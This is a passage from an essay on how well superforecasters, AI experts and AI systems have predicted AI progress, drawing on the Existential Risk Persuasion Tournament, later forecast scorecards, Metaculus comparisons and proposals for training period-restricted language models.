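The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried to get around this problem by asking the same people about both the near and the distant future. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Bridget Williams and the institute report that 89 superforecasters and 80 experts took part. When the institute announced the results, it explained that each group might have insight into the future, the experts because they knew the subjects and the superforecasters because they had a record of accuracy over short periods.

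The median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, while the median superforecaster gave about 2%. For human extinction caused by AI, the figures were 3% and 0.4%. The participants had months to persuade one another, but their forecasts hardly changed.

We can't tell from the years since then who was right. If we spread the experts' 12% evenly over the years to 2100, it implies about a 99.3% chance that the first four years would pass safely. The superforecasters' estimate implies a 99.9% chance. Four safe years therefore favor the superforecasters by about half of one percent.

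The short-term questions were more informative. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group gave to what AI systems went on to do:

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its actual score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
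| Its actual score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its actual score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Superforecasters and experts both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. Both overestimated progress in climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The superforecasters seem to have expected less change than the experts in both fields, which made them more accurate on carbon capture but less accurate on AI. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

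The institute found practically no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about any of the long-term risks. It had hoped to use that accuracy to judge whose views about the distant future deserve more trust. But a forecaster who underestimated a test score may still be right that AI won't kill anybody. More questions will be resolved in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

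### Eighteen months of surprises

Forecasters kept making the same error after the tournament. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts covering the previous 18 months, including his own. He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress most, while AI experts had underestimated it less. Company leaders were usually a little too optimistic, so he suggested reading their "six months" as six to 18 months.

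One forecast by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, fits this rule. In March 2025 he expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. In May 2026, AI was still writing only a little over 80% of the approved code, even at Anthropic.

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters, but his forecasts were also often far too low. The table gives some of the forecasts he checked. FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

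| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

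The largest forecasting error was in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers were surveyed about when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. OpenAI published a solution to the one on the equations of fluid flow in September 2026, and Alpöge and Claude's computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, midway through 2026 the best human and AI forecasters still gave it a 5% chance of happening that year.

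Forecasters haven't always underestimated AI progress. At the start of 2025, several hundred people predicted how AI would score on a set of tests that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The forecast for a test of hacking skills was 20 points too low, but the others were fairly close. The forecasters had just seen the FrontierMath record jump from 2% to 24%, so they knew how fast AI was improving, and they had to look only one year ahead.

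### Which outside view failed?

Superforecasters usually start with a base rate and adjust it a little for the case at hand. This works for elections and wars but worked badly for AI. Astral Codex Ten reports two explanations from people in the field. One is that AI is an exception, where the hedgehog's method of reasoning from one big idea has beaten the fox's method of drawing on many. The big idea is scaling, the finding that models improve in a regular way as developers give them more computing power and data. The other explanation is that AI's abilities tend to improve together, so a single mistake threw off forecasts on many questions.

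On the four AI questions in the tournament, the experts gave the actual outcomes about two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. Multiplying the four ratios favors the experts by about 65 to 1, but this is valid only if the questions were independent. If one cause lay behind all four results, they count for little more than one question, and a ratio of between 2 and 4 to 1 is fairer.

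Forecasters could also have avoided much of the error while still taking the outside view, by extending the current trend. In the tournament, a simple program that did this was at least as accurate as the median of all the participants' forecasts, and more accurate than individual participants. Most of those questions weren't about AI, but Todd's account of his own misses suggests the same thing. AI had started improving faster in 2024, and he didn't know whether the faster pace would last. He often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one, when extending the new one would have been more accurate.

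But a forecaster has to decide which trend to extend, and on what scale. Suppose a model's score on a test rises from 2% to 4% in six months. Adding two points every six months gives 12% after two more years, while doubling the score every six months gives 64%. Todd says he hadn't fully appreciated this difference. Scores can't exceed 100%, so even a forecaster who picks the better scale has to judge when the growth will slow.

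Skeptics who rely on history can therefore keep using the outside view, but they can't assume that little will change. The successful forecasts give believers only limited support, because they mostly extended existing trends and didn't depend on an intelligence explosion. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI soon takes over AI research, was one of the most accurate forecasts Todd checked, and events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted.

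### Better machines and ordinary jobs

Forecasts of AI companies' revenue were too low, but most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on total economic output or employment by now.

Some well-known AI researchers expected far too much. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, predicted that within five years computers would read medical scans better than radiologists, and that the profession would then disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that faster reading made scans cheaper, so hospitals did more of them. He also said he had based his idea of the job on a former student who did nothing but read scans and "didn't particularly like people". His forecast depended on how hospitals work as well as on neural networks.

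Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, concludes that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, while those who predicted that it would transform the world have not yet been. He finds the lack of disruption puzzling, but it is less puzzling given how slowly people adopted earlier inventions. A forecaster can predict AI's test scores correctly without predicting how a bank or a school will use it.

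Several AI leaders have made forecasts that we can soon check. Digg reported in November 2026 that Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, puts the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%, and provisionally at 65%. He means an AI that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can. In 2011 his estimate already centered on 2028. The Free Press Journal reported in October that his co-founder Demis Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis uses a more demanding definition, which covers the full range of human mental abilities. In 2025 Amodei warned that AI could push American unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The rate was 4.0% in November 2026.

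If 2028 begins without Minimal AGI, Legg may still have been well calibrated, because events with a 65% chance fail to happen about a third of the time. People could also disagree about what "typically" covers. But the 2011 forecast gave a date and a spread of probabilities, and Muehlhauser could rarely find records like that.

### From eighteen months to several decades

A good record over 18 months is weak evidence about the decades after superintelligence. Von Foerster's population curve stayed on track for more than thirty years, then failed because the conditions behind it changed. The AI trends that have held come from a period when people designed the models and companies could keep buying more computers. Progress could become much faster than the trend if machines take over the design work, or slower if the money runs out.

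The recent surprises also give little support to the unpredictability thesis. Forecasters misjudged 2026 for ordinary reasons, such as choosing the wrong trend, even though no superintelligence was involved. The record better supports strong skeptics, who distrust all long-range forecasts of technology. But they can't use it to argue that superintelligence is far off, since most of the errors were underestimates of progress. Poor forecasting is a reason to widen the range of dates at both ends.

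Most people give ranges that are too narrow when they forecast. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, the computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini describes asking his readers for ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answers to questions about AI. On one question, about programming contests, readers could have made sure they were right by answering "between 0% and 100%", but they gave ranges so narrow and so far apart that at most half could contain the answer.

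### Machines as forecasters

AI systems may become better at forecasting than the people who have made these mistakes. Metaculus, a website where people compete to predict events, regularly compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems. The AI systems trailed by 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, by 1.25 in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in the summer (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). If the two groups were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the latest one about 94% of the time. The best individual forecasters are still people, as four of the ten professionals beat every AI system.

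AI forecasting improved faster than expected. In February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI could pass the site's professional forecasters by the middle of 2027, but within months the gap between them was too small to measure reliably. In September, an AI system won the site's open contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on another test in July. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from July 2024, when the superforecasters worked largely alone and rarely updated their answers. The complaint is fair, because AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* found that teamwork and frequent updating helped set the best forecasters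 apart. But the complaint doesn't explain the narrow gap on Metaculus, where the professionals made their forecasts in 2026.

All of these tests use questions that close within months. A typical one from Metaculus was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter of 2026. An AI that answers such questions well may be no better than a person at predicting what the world will be like in 2060.

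How much further ahead a better forecaster can see depends on the subject. In weather forecasting, small measurement errors grow quickly. If they double every two days, measurements a thousand times as accurate extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Tetlock thinks small accidents limit political forecasts in much the same way. Where a trend is slow and steady, a better understanding of its causes could extend forecasts by decades.

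Questions about the world after superintelligence are also conditional, since they ask what would happen if somebody built a superintelligence, perhaps under certain laws or with certain goals. Astral Codex Ten reports that about a year earlier AI systems did much worse on conditional questions than on plain ones, as if they hadn't quite understood the conditional ones. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute said that telling an AI forecaster to assume superintelligence is near doesn't help, because the forecaster then raises its estimates on every question about AI without working out what the assumption implies.

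Researchers could test AI on long-range forecasts without waiting decades. In *Vintage Large Language Models*, Evans proposes training models only on text from before a certain date, such as 2019, 1900 or even 200 AD. A model trained only on text up to 1930 could answer thousands of questions about 1960, and researchers could score the answers immediately. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes such a model and some of its problems. Later information can leak into the training data, for example through a 1960 preface to a 1925 book, and poor scans of old print make the model much weaker.

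The version most relevant to the singularity would train a model on text from before 1700 and ask it about 1900, because the Industrial Revolution came in between. If it predicted 1900 about as well as a similar model predicted across two calmer centuries, that would suggest that forecasting can still work across a great change in how the world works. However, little text survives from before 1700, and question writers would have to avoid giving away the answers. For example, asking how many miles of railroad Britain would have in 1900 would reveal that railroads will be invented.
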